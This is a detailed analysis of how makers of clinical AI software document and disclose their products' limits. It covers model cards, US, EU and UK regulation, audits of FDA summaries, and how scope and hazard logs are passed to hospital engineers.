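An exclusion is useful when someone can tell that it applies. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) includes a card for software that estimates bone density from routine CT scans. The card excludes scans with severe artifacts or with metal hardware obscuring the vertebrae, which a radiologist can see. It also excludes "out-of distribution protocols", meaning scanner settings unlike those in the development data. A radiologist cannot apply that exclusion without a list of the settings the developers tested.

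The documentation should also give a reason for each exclusion. CHAI's template has a single field for "cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases", where a maker could list a use that harms patients and one that nobody has studied without distinguishing them. Brajer and colleagues left some sections of their fact sheet empty until they had evidence, but writing "not tested" in those sections would be clearer.

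Sendak and colleagues argue that an AUC gives "no actionable guidance" to a clinician who has just received an alert. Counts of alerts are easier to use. If the Duke hospital raised its threshold from 0.04 to 0.10, alerts per 100 admissions would fall from 11.9 to 4.8 and correct alerts from 1.5 to 1.1. A ward manager can weigh that trade-off without knowing statistics. The counts need a date, however, because they depend on the death rate, which fell from 3.0% in the 2014–2015 test data to 1.6% in the 2019 silent test. At a threshold that identifies 60% of deaths, the share of alerts that were correct fell from 12% to 8.5%, though the AUC barely changed.

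CHAI's sample card has all the right headings but can still mislead. Aidoc tested its software on 220 scans and reported a sensitivity of 96% (95% interval 90% to 99%) and a specificity of 95% (89% to 98%). These percentages correspond to 4 missed bleeds out of 104 and 6 false alarms among 116 normal scans. Nearly half of the test scans showed a bleed, a far higher share than most emergency departments would see. If only 5% of scans showed a bleed, about half of the alerts would be false. The card lists positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, as one of the study's measures but gives no figure for it.

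The same card lists "None" under known biases, although Aidoc had no data on the patients' race. It also reports no statistically significant differences by age, gender or location, but a test that produced four misses could hardly have detected such a difference. A more accurate entry would be "not tested by race; too few errors to compare other groups". CHAI said the example was still under review and was not an endorsement.

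The card lists as a known risk that a missed bleed might take up more of the radiologist's time, but the greater danger is to the patient. The software moves urgent scans up the queue, so a patient whose bleed it misses waits their normal turn, or longer if radiologists have learned to leave unflagged scans until last. The most useful entry under what the output does not mean would be that a scan without an alert may still show a bleed.

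Even the version field can cause confusion. The 2024 card gives the version as "V2", while the registry entry gives "ICH-02-RT" with the same release date. Hospital staff need the version name that appears in their own software, or they cannot tell whether the published results apply to the version they use.

### Scope in a form that software can check

Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, designed a clinical card that records much of the scope as structured data. Their main example is a model that predicts flare-ups (exacerbations) of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, over the next 12 months. The values are illustrative, so the example tests the card but provides no evidence about a working product.

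The card limits the model to hospital outpatients aged 40 or older who have a confirmed diagnosis of COPD and at least 12 months of earlier records. It defines the diagnosis by code (255573 and its subtypes) in OMOP, a shared format and vocabulary for health records. A hospital that uses OMOP can therefore count how many of its patients the model covers before buying it.

The card's section on contraindications and out-of-scope uses excludes diagnosing COPD, distinguishing it from asthma and grading its severity. It also excludes children, patients without a confirmed diagnosis and patients whose records are too short.

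A 67-year-old outpatient with diagnosed COPD and three years of records is within scope. She would be out of scope if she had moved to the area eight months ago and her old records had not been transferred. A 58-year-old smoker with a chronic cough but no COPD diagnosis is also out of scope, and the clinician should not use the score to find out whether he has COPD.

The card's exclusions do not cover everyone outside the target group. A 35-year-old with COPD is too young for that group, but the exclusions mention only children, so a clinician who read only the exclusions would think the model covered him. An engineer who programmed the software to block only the listed exclusions would make the same mistake.

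The structured definition reveals another weakness, which is that a diagnosis counts as "confirmed" if the code occurs at least once in the data. Doctors sometimes record a code while they are still investigating, so some of these patients may not have the disease. Readers can object to this definition because they can see it, whereas a free-text card might have left "confirmed" unexplained.

Unlike CHAI's template, SMART has separate fields for contraindications and warnings, but the example uses the contraindications field loosely. Nothing in the example suggests that a prediction from eight months of records would harm anyone. By the standard for drug labels, a patient with eight months of records belongs under "not tested".

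The card also lists the developer's claimed performance separately from the performance found in an evaluation. For the COPD model, the claimed figures include an AUC of 0.78 and a Brier score of 0.14 (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect). The validated figures are marked "pending". A card for the first Epic sepsis model would have shown a claimed AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 and a validated AUC of 0.63, measured in Michigan. However, SMART does not yet require anyone independent to confirm the validated figures, so readers have to trust that they were entered honestly.

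The example also includes a plan for detecting changes in the model's limits, with quarterly reviews of calibration and subgroup results, and revalidation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or prevalence shifts by more than 10%. The card should specify whether that 10% is a relative change, such as a rise from 20% to 22%, or a change in percentage points, such as a rise from 20% to 30%.

SMART can also assign different people to write, review and publish a card. It stores a digital fingerprint of each version on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can secretly alter. A hospital can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has changed the card since publication, but a card published with a false claim would still pass this check.

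### Rewriting a vague warning

The COPD card includes a warning that the output is a risk estimate and not a diagnosis, which prevents a specific mistake. It goes on to recommend interpreting the output with clinical judgment, which clinicians would presumably do anyway. Many warnings consist only of advice of this second kind. A typical one might read:

> Predictions may be less reliable when patient data are incomplete.

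A doctor cannot tell from this how much missing data matters, whether the score is likely to be too high or too low, or what to do about it. For the Duke mortality model, the published results support a better version:

> If vital signs, laboratory results or medication data are missing, a low score is not reassuring. In testing, among patients who died, the model flagged 33% of those with missing data and 57% of those with complete data. The patient needs the same assessment as they would without the model, though a high score still deserves attention.

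The last sentence is based on the model's specificity, which was 99% for patients with missing data and 94% for the others, so the model seldom raised false alarms about patients with gaps in their records. All these figures apply at a threshold of 0.075. The warning matters because the software returns a score even when data are missing. Brajer and colleagues designed it to treat a missing test as information, since doctors often skip tests for patients who seem well.

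The AI experts whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed wanted mixed teams to write the warnings and suggested looking for misuses during prototype tests and practice sessions. The Duke team similarly found its most important restriction through a question in a planning discussion. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* also divides the work, assigning the sections on bias and risks to a "sociotechnic", a person who studies how technology affects people, and recommending that this person help with out-of-scope uses.

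### What clinicians and AI experts asked for

Mingels and colleagues showed eight clinicians and eight AI experts three documents about the same model: a model card, a Model Facts label and TRIPOD-AI, a reporting checklist for journal articles. The clinicians mainly wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. One asked whether a model built on patients with N1 cancer, an early stage of spread to the lymph nodes, would suit a patient with N2. The clinicians also asked where the data came from, which patients the developers had excluded, and how many patients fell into each category.

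They also wanted the total number of patients, which the Model Facts example left out, because they took a large number as a sign of reliability. They were only partly right, because the number and type of patients in the validation study are better guides to reliability.

Some participants preferred performance to be reported as sensitivity and specificity at a threshold relevant to treatment, or as plain counts of false positives and false negatives. Clinicians asked for graphs, and the AI experts wanted to add an uncertainty range to help clinicians recognize borderline cases. Participants did not agree on how to present performance or on what level was acceptable, so a template alone cannot be used to decide whether a model is good enough.

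Participants liked the first page of Model Facts most and the model card least. TRIPOD-AI had more of the information they wanted about patients, but some clinicians said they might as well read the whole paper. Participants wanted a short summary inside the software they already use, with further detail on request, and none of them thought a single fixed document was ideal. They also suggested workshops and practice sessions.

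This ranking of the formats is weak evidence. Everyone saw the documents in the same order, and the researchers varied the layout, using bullet points in one, prose in another and a table in the third. Participants may have been reacting to the order or layout rather than the content. Mingels and colleagues also cite a study by Frey and colleagues in which readers did not understand the performance table in Model Facts, so a format's popularity does not show that readers understand it.

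The list of needs is more credible than the ranking, because a small sample can reveal common concerns. If the eight clinicians had been a random sample, and everyone with a given need had mentioned it, a need shared by 30% of clinicians would have had a 94% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁸). A need shared by 10% would have had only a 57% chance. Even if all eight had agreed on something, up to 31% of clinicians could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level.

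The real uncertainty is larger because the sample was not random. The researchers recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn, and some participants already knew the lead researcher. Of the 26 clinicians invited, 18 did not take part, eight of them for lack of time. Those who took part were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and busier clinicians might want even less to read. The researchers also stopped at eight participants per group, as planned, without checking whether more interviews would raise new concerns.

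### One line, one page, full file

The clinicians asked for more information and less reading, and both requests are reasonable. A document is dangerous if it does not list the excluded patients or is so long that nobody finishes it.

In two experiments outside medicine, people did better with shorter documents. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, asked 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system, using either a short card or a full report. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The paper also cites an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand, though the short version slightly reduced their trust in the AI. Neither experiment tested clinicians making decisions about patients, where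 a missing detail could matter more than in an email.

Layered documentation can satisfy both requests, with one line on the screen, one page behind it, and a full file behind that. Different readers would stop at different layers.

| Layer | Who needs it | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| One line on screen | The treating clinician, with a patient | The limit that affects this patient's result, such as "Laboratory results missing: a low score is not reassuring" |
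| One page | The treating clinician before first using the system; the hospital AI committee when comparing products | Intended use, patients included and excluded, contraindications, main results with intervals, known failures, version and contact |
| Full file | Regulators, integration engineers and the committee's technical reviewers | Study methods, all subgroup results, input formats and ranges, monitoring plans and the history of changes |

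Choosing what goes into the top layer is harder than keeping it short. In Aidoc's registry entry, the out-of-scope field restricts the software to triage by trained specialists and refers readers to a separate user guide for warnings and precautions. The general description is therefore on the page, but the warnings are in a document that fewer people will open. It would be better to put any limit that could change what the clinician does next on the screen or the page, and to leave details such as the company's security certificates in the file.

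A committee evaluating an AI product needs more information than the page provides. CHAI's *How Transparency Can Accelerate Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes a meeting of 15 health systems that reported spending between two weeks and two months evaluating a single AI product. They spent much of that time dealing with missing documents and asking the vendor repeated questions. The card answered many of the descriptive questions, but the committees also wanted to know about continuous monitoring, incident response and data handling. CHAI promotes the card and so is not a neutral judge of its value, but it does report these gaps.

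Engineers need the file in machine-readable form. A draft guide from HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, includes Aidoc's card as structured text with a labeled field for each item. If the scope is structured too, as in the COPD example, an engineer can use the same entry to check a patient's age and diagnosis and to produce the line on the screen.

Clinicians could also reach the deeper layers by asking questions. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes an interface in which a clinician can ask a language model which variables a cardiovascular risk score uses and which patients its developers studied. This would save clinicians from searching a long file, but the language model could get an exclusion wrong, so each answer should link to the original entry.

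Each layer is another place where a limit can go out of date. If the maker corrects the full file after an update but leaves the old limit on the screen, the clinician will follow the old limit. Makers can reduce this risk by storing each limit once and generating all three layers from that entry.

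## What regulators require and what manufacturers publish

The law only partly determines which of a product's recorded limits its maker discloses. A device maker must give evidence to a regulator, usually publish some of it, and supply users with instructions. A limit that appears in the evidence given to the regulator, the published material or the instructions can be missing from the other two.

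### When US device law applies

In the United States, these duties cover only software that legally counts as a medical device. Congress has excluded some decision support software from that category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). To qualify for the exclusion, the software must display medical information or make recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to independently review the basis for any recommendations. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify. A program that detects bleeding on a CT scan is therefore a device, but a tool that suggests a drug and shows the supporting guideline may not be.

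Under the FDA's 2022 guidance on this exclusion, software that offered a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. In January 2026, the agency said it would not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option was clinically appropriate and the software met the other conditions. The Congressional Research Service calls the agency's recent updates "somewhat deregulatory".

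Software outside device law needs no FDA-reviewed label and no public summary of evidence. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion article by the founder of the company Precoh, points out that models built by hospitals often fall outside device law too. A separate rule required disclosures about predictive tools in health-record software, whether or not the tools were devices, but in January 2026 the government proposed removing those requirements.

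### What US law requires of a device maker

The general binding rule for US labeling requires a prescription device to come with enough information for a licensed practitioner to use it safely for its intended purpose. The rule does not mention AUCs, results by scanner or patients excluded from a study, though the FDA sets extra labeling requirements for some types of device.

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Information about the device then goes to three places.

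| Recipient | What it receives | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA, in confidence | The full application, including test reports, risk analysis, proposed labeling and a description of the screens | The application is mandatory; much of the AI-specific content is only recommended |
| The public | A summary of the evidence, without trade secrets or confidential commercial information | Mandatory for most authorizations, although a 510(k) applicant may instead promise to supply information on request |
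| The user | The label, the instructions for use and whatever the software shows on screen | Labeling is mandatory, but the general rule leaves most AI-specific details to the maker |

The public summary of a 510(k) device must include the basis for the FDA's finding that the product is equivalent to an older one. A short summary can meet this requirement and still give a hospital little information about which patients the product suits.

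### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) suggests that an AI device's labeling list compatible equipment, explain the effect of missing inputs and the meaning of the output, and give the sources and size of the development and test data. It also suggests reporting performance with confidence intervals and breaking it down by patient characteristics, site and equipment. If a hospital can change the alert threshold, the labeling should give the performance at each setting and explain how a clinician can tell which setting is active.

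The draft also asks for "all known limitations", including those too minor for a contraindication, warning or precaution. Its example is a rare form of a disease that only a few patients in the training data had. A doctor should know that the data was this limited when the software suggests that diagnosis. Manufacturers could use this category for the "not tested" entries that existing documents often lack.

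Telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it. The FDA says this specifically about poor performance in some groups of patients. For example, if an AI system misses a third of cancers on images from one scanner, the manufacturer might have to block its use with that scanner or fix the software instead of adding a warning to the manual.

When a maker relies on information to control a risk, the draft recommends testing whether users can find the information and apply it in a clinical decision. A full usability validation is expected only for devices with a "critical task", which is one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. For other devices, the maker can choose its own test or may not need to submit one. The maker and the regulator can disagree about whether reading a risk score is a critical task, and the answer affects how much evidence the maker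 has to produce.

The guidance is not final. The FDA put it on a lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways.

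### The FDA's example model card

The draft includes a completed model card for an invented product that screens for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall, using a 10-second electrocardiogram (ECG). The card is optional, and the FDA does not want manufacturers to treat it as a template. Its weaknesses still matter because it is the agency's most concrete example of good disclosure.

The invented study covers 25,000 patients in five health systems. It reports a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%, with narrow intervals, and lists the four compatible ECG machines. The accompanying summary gives the results as counts. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and the software correctly flags 168 of them and wrongly flags 136 of the other 800.

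However, the study excluded patients with pacemakers, while the indications for use cover patients over 22 without mentioning pacemakers. The exclusion appears further down the card, in the study description. A clinician who reads only the indications would think the software suits a 70-year-old with a pacemaker. The card should list pacemakers as "not tested" beside the indications, or as a contraindication if there is evidence of harm.

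Every patient in the study had an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) within 30 days of the ECG, because the researchers needed one to establish who had the disease. But the card lists the product's benefit as screening where heart imaging may not be available. Patients whose doctors ordered an echocardiogram probably had more heart disease than the people who would be screened in those settings. If only 2% of the people screened had Disease X, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 17 correct alerts and 167 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 9% of alerts would be correct instead of 55%.

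The card's warning about small groups is also misplaced. According to the card, performance in people under 40 may not be fully characterized because they made up only 10% of participants, but that is still 2,500 people. The card has no such warning for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who made up 0.3%, or about 75 people, of whom perhaps 15 had the disease. If the software found 13 of those 15, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 60% to 98%.

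Finally, the software returns an error message when an ECG fails its quality checks, but neither the card nor the summary gives the failure rate. Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA illustrates why this rate matters with a hypothetical pair of skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. The app that rejected more photographs would look more accurate because it had discarded the difficult cases. The agency recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating the results with every rejected case counted as an error.

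### European and British duties

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, is more specific than the general US labeling rule. It requires the instructions for use to state the intended purpose, indications, contraindications, target patients and intended users. The instructions must also cover performance, remaining risks and, for software, the required hardware and network.

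Most diagnostic AI software in the EU needs approval from a notified body, an independent organization that certifies devices and reviews the maker's technical file in confidence. The maker must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. For most imaging software, EU law therefore requires detailed instructions for users but no public summary like the FDA's.

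Article 13 of the EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes medical devices that a notified body must assess. The system's instructions for use must give its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, and the information needed to interpret an output. Where appropriate, they must also give specifications for the input data and the system's performance for particular groups. These instructions go to the "deployer", such as a hospital, and the article does not require the manufacturer to publish them.

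As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2, 2028. The next month, it proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. Article 13 does not yet bind device makers in December 2026 on any of these timetables.

In the United Kingdom, the 2024 principles that the MHRA issued with its US and Canadian counterparts describe good practice and create no new legal duty. They recommend disclosing known failure modes, poorly represented patient groups and situations in which a hospital's data will not match the development data. They also cover the timing of warnings, which could appear at a high-risk step in the work or when the software detects a particular input. The invented ECG product, for example, might show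 a message whenever the patient's record mentions a pacemaker.

### What the public summaries contain

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the public FDA summaries of 691 AI devices authorized between 1995 and July 2023. It records each item separately and does not give the summaries an overall score.

| Item | Summaries that reported it (of 691) |
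|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53%) |
| Sample size | 323 (47%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24%) |
| Number of study sites | 127 (18%) |
| Performance by patient subgroup | 60 (9%) |
| Positive predictive value | 43 (6%) |
| Potential risks to health | 42 (6%) |
| Participants' demographic characteristics | 31 (4%) |
| Patient outcomes | 3 (less than 1%) |

Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 participants, usually too few to compare results by age, sex or scanner.

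Some of the gaps are less serious than they look. The 691 devices include whole PET/CT scanners with some AI inside, for which sensitivity for a disease may not be a sensible measure. This does not explain a missing sample size or study design when the manufacturer has run a clinical study. The FDA may also have seen figures that the summary leaves out. Lin and colleagues add that they found nothing relevant to their analysis in the devices' instructions for use, so it is unclear how much information users receive beyond the summary.

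Reporting has improved in some respects and worsened in others. Nineteen percent of devices authorized from 2021 onward had reported subgroup results, up from 3% of earlier devices. Over the same period, the share with reported safety assessment results fell from 37% to 13%.

Other audits also found many devices with no public clinical evidence. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes an analysis of 903 devices, 56% of which had clinical performance studies available at the time of clearance. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that manufacturers of 23% of devices reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier product. This can be lawful under the 510(k) pathway, so these audits mostly show how little the law requires manufacturers to publish, rather than widespread violations.

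### Three outcome studies for 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They collected trial numbers from the FDA's public summaries, checked ClinicalTrials.gov, and searched PubMed for studies of patient outcomes.

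Thirty-four devices (2.5%) were linked to registered trials. Twelve of the trials had posted results and twelve had led to a journal article. Three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or ability to function. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy. Twenty-five of the 34 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer, and nine reported any results by subgroup. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial, compared with 12 of the 126 cardiovascular devices.

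The paper describes the 34 trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, but its table classifies four as retrospective. The more important weakness is that the search could easily miss a trial that the maker did not mention in its FDA summary. The table lists no trial run solely in one country outside the United States, although the paper cites MASAI, a large randomized trial of mammography software in Sweden.

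An earlier study, reported by MedTech Dive, used a different method and found 148 AI devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomized trials. It counted any test in patient care or on newly collected data, whether or not the trial was registered. The figure of 34 is best read as the number of devices whose trials an outsider can trace from public records. The true number of tested devices is probably higher, but there is no evidence here that most devices have outcome trials.

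### What the counts reveal about safety

A device without an outcome trial belongs in the "not tested" category for patient outcomes, even if its maker has tested its accuracy thoroughly. Such a device is not necessarily dangerous, and some devices have little need of an outcome trial. A study of image quality may be enough for software that only reduces noise in an image. A trial matters more for software that decides which patients a doctor sees first, because that order can affect who survives.

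Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they cannot show that AI devices are tested less than others. They cite the first Epic sepsis model's poor results in Michigan as an example of the danger of weak evidence. That model had not gone through FDA clearance, so it is better evidence about software outside device law than about the 1,357 devices in their review.

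Incident reports are not much more informative. Lin and colleagues found 489 reported adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, involving 36 of the 691 devices they studied. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices. Adverse event and recall rates are lower than for other 510(k) devices such as implants, but a broken implant is easier to notice than a wrong prediction. If software misses a tumor and the radiologist does too, the cancer may surface a year later without anyone connecting it to the software.

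Many recalls had nothing to do with AI, such as those for a cracking probe handle and for grease that caused marks on scans. Two were more relevant to stated limits. One product's low sensitivity delayed diagnosis and treatment, and another product's labeling lacked precautionary statements.

The counts show that hospitals, clinicians and patients usually cannot check from public documents whether a device helps patients. They also cannot tell a well-tested product from a poorly tested one if neither maker publishes its results.

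### The makers' case for disclosing less

Most performance limits can be published without revealing trade secrets. Manufacturers have a legitimate interest in protecting details of their training data and methods, which may have taken years to develop and could help a competitor. The FDA's draft already lets them remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public summary. But a competitor could not rebuild a mammography system from knowing that it found 23 of 35 cancers on one scanner. Publishing such a result might reduce sales, but buyers have reason to want any result that could change their decision.

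Cost is a stronger objection to demands for new trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that a trial is difficult to run across hospitals with different record systems, and that the software may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which responds to the FDA's (2026) questions about generative AI, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

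Abulibdeh and colleagues nevertheless want every device to undergo an outcome trial with at least 2,000 patients after clearance. No single sample size suits every product. In the pediatric sepsis study described earlier, deaths among children with sepsis fell from 6% to 4%. A randomized trial would need about 3,700 children with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. Sepsis occurs in 0.3% of emergency visits, so finding that many children would take more than a million visits. For noise-reduction software, 2,000 patients would be more than necessary. It makes more sense to require outcome trials for devices whose output directly changes treatment or decides who gets care first, and to accept accuracy studies for the rest.

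Cost is a much weaker argument against publishing the results of tests that the maker has already done. If the maker keeps the results to itself, each hospital has to request them or repeat the work. The Regulatory Review makes this argument about the health-record rule, and expects that removing the rule will shift the burden onto buyers. The 15 health systems that met with CHAI already carry much of that burden.

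Manufacturers also worry about liability. If a company publishes a weakness, an injured patient's lawyer could use it to help prove that the company knew about a danger. But US patients can also sue over a missing warning. Fear of lawsuits may lead a manufacturer to list every conceivable caution so that it can blame the clinician for whatever goes wrong. Regulators could discourage this by asking for the evidence behind each warning and the specific action it calls for, as the FDA's drug guidance does.

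The last objection is that nobody reads long labels. Layered documents address this by keeping the on-screen text short while giving the hospital's technical reviewers the full results. The FDA's draft has 14 headings for labeling content, and a maker that filled in all of them could produce a document that no busy clinician would finish. The FDA cautions that extra information can make a device harder to understand, and suggests digital labels with expandable sections.

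## Passing limits to engineers and hospitals, and keeping them current

Labels and public summaries are written for buyers and clinicians, but many limits first matter when engineers connect the software to a hospital's machines. For example, the score at which mammography software recommends recalling a woman for more tests may not suit every X-ray machine, as the Swiss and Swedish studies showed.

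*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on stored images from five UK screening services and found this limit. The system recommended recall for 6.3% of women imaged on an older X-ray machine, the Hologic Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions. A hospital told only that the system works with Hologic machines would not know it might need a different threshold.

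### What the integration engineer needs

A radiologist can act on a sentence such as "recall rates are higher on newer machines", but an engineer has to turn it into settings and needs exact values for several things a clinician never sees.

| What the engineer needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Input formats and units | A normal result for creatinine, a kidney test, is about 1 in US units and about 88 in British ones. A model that expects one unit and receives the other may return a confident, wrong score. |
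| Supported equipment, by model and software version | The manufacturer's name alone does not distinguish the two Hologic machines. |
| Missing-data behavior | The software may refuse to give a score, fill in a typical value, or give a score anyway, as the Duke mortality model does. |
| Thresholds | The engineer must know which value is active, where it came from and who may change it. |
| Logging | Staff can trace affected patients later only if the log holds each input, score, threshold and version number. |
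| Failure behavior | Someone must read the case if the software rejects it or the network goes down. |

In the London part of the study, much of this work lay outside the model. Google's system ran in the cloud, and a local relay checked the national screening software for new clinic lists, fetched the images, replaced the women's identities with codes and sent the images on. The screening software could not record the AI's results automatically, and it required a reason for every recall, which the AI did not provide. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed still ran their work on paper, partly to check that the right results went out.

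The system also rejects images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, image sets with missing or extra views, and images from women with breast implants. UK screening requires two readers, so if the AI replaces the second, a person must still be available to read the rejected cases. The display should distinguish "the AI found nothing" from "the AI did not run", since a blank field could mean either.

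A short outage need not delay anyone if the software retries failed cases and eventually alerts someone to those that keep failing. In London, the AI typically finished 18 minutes after the screening visit, while the first human reading came about two days later, so there was time to retry.

### Writing scope as conditions that software can check

Engineers of automated vehicles use the term operational design domain for the explicit list of conditions they have designed a system to work in, such as types of road, weather and times of day. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to write one, with separate entries for conditions such as rainfall, lighting and connectivity. Each statement includes a condition, excludes it or allows it conditionally. ISO calls for objective boundaries, so a rainfall limit would be given in millimeters per hour rather than as "light rain",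 which readers could interpret differently.

BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) gives British developers guidance and examples for applying the standard. ASAM, an industry standards group, has worked on a version that machines can interpret, in which every attribute is measurable and verifiable.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes how aviation engineers start with the conditions in which the whole product must work, then allocate them to each system, subsystem and component. Dividing up the conditions this way would help in hospitals too. A screening program defines its scope by age and risk, but its AI component also depends on pixel counts and machine software, which clinicians are unlikely to think of checking.

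A scope statement for the Google system could take the same form. In the example below, the first five rules follow the study's conditions, and the last two are additions that its results suggest.

| Condition | Rule | Where the software finds the value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Include 50 to 70 | Date of birth |
| Reason for visit | Include routine screening; exclude special screening for women at higher risk | Appointment type |
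| Views | Include only the four standard views | Image file |
| Image size | Exclude anything below 3,000 × 2,000 pixels | Image file |
| Breast implants | Exclude | Screening record, if staff entered it |
| X-ray machine | Include listed models; allow the Selenia Dimensions only with its own threshold | Image file |
| Machine software | Include listed versions; hold cases from any new version until the hospital has tested it | Image file |

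An engineer can program every row, whereas "for use with compatible equipment" leaves the engineer to guess. Software could then check each patient automatically.

However, patients are harder to specify than roads, because a car can measure rain itself, while hospital software often depends on what someone typed into the record. If the record doesn't mention implants, the woman may have none, or nobody may have asked.

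It is also hard to know which conditions belong on the list. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation, so test cases should at least cover the essential scenarios in the design. With patients, even the essential ones may be unknown, as they were when INFLUENCE's contralateral predictions failed in Leuven. Even seven conditions with three possible values each produce 2,187 combinations, and most studies would have few or no patients in many of them.

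Some limits can be seen only in totals across patients. If the threshold no longer suited a clinic's population, the AI could recall twice as many women as it should, even if every woman satisfied all seven rules.

### The safety case and the hazard log

Two standards in the English National Health Service (NHS) assign the job of dealing with failures, which a list of conditions does not do. DCB0129 applies to makers of health software and DCB0160 to the organizations that use it. Both require a hazard log, which records how the system could harm a patient, what reduces the danger and what risk remains. Both also require a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the work for the maker and for the organization using the software.

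The maker must give its safety case report to the hospital. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the risk file device makers keep under ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk, is mainly for manufacturers and regulators, while the DCB0129 documents are designed for clinical safety governance in the NHS. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, says that these documents must enable a hospital to make an informed risk assessment. It also requires version control or timestamps in the hazard log, so that the hospital can see what has changed since it last looked.

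The software supplier Concentric Health wrote its *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* for its NHS customers. The hospital uses the template to list the supplier documents it has reviewed. The hospital must then keep a local log of its own circumstances, controls and remaining risks, and add new hazards as they appear.

For the mammography threshold, the two logs might contain these entries:

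| | Maker's log (DCB0129) | Hospital's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The threshold does not suit the machine, so the AI recalls too many women or misses cancers | The same hazard on the hospital's own machines |
| Controls | Set a threshold for each tested model; reject images from other models | Test the threshold on recent local images; compare AI and human recall rates every week |
| Remaining risk | New software on a tested machine may change its images | Equipment staff may install new software without telling the screening team |
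| Next step | Tell the hospital which versions were tested and ask it to report upgrades | Require the safety officer's approval before any upgrade |

The maker cannot control when a hospital upgrades its X-ray machines, so it has to make the hospital responsible for managing that part of the hazard. This works only if the hospital can carry out the task. An instruction like "The hospital should monitor performance" only transfers the blame, because it does not specify what to measure, what result is too high or how to respond.

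NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the current versions of the standards to 2018, which makes them older than most of the AI they now cover. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. New legal powers allow stricter duties, including for software suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers only for future revisions. All the focus groups it held in 2025 identified gaps in the standards, including AI governance.

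A public consultation followed, with a closing date of September 11, 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page. In its questionnaire, NHS England asked whether the standards should cover connections to other companies' systems and risks that pass between systems. Both questions apply to an X-ray upgrade that disrupts a separate AI product.

Many hospitals have not done the work that existing standards require. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* describes freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations. Those that supplied data reported 14,747 uses of digital health products, of which more than 10,000 had no documented safety assurance. In the median organization, about a quarter of products were fully assured. The figures cover all kinds of digital products, so the rate for AI alone could be higher or lower.

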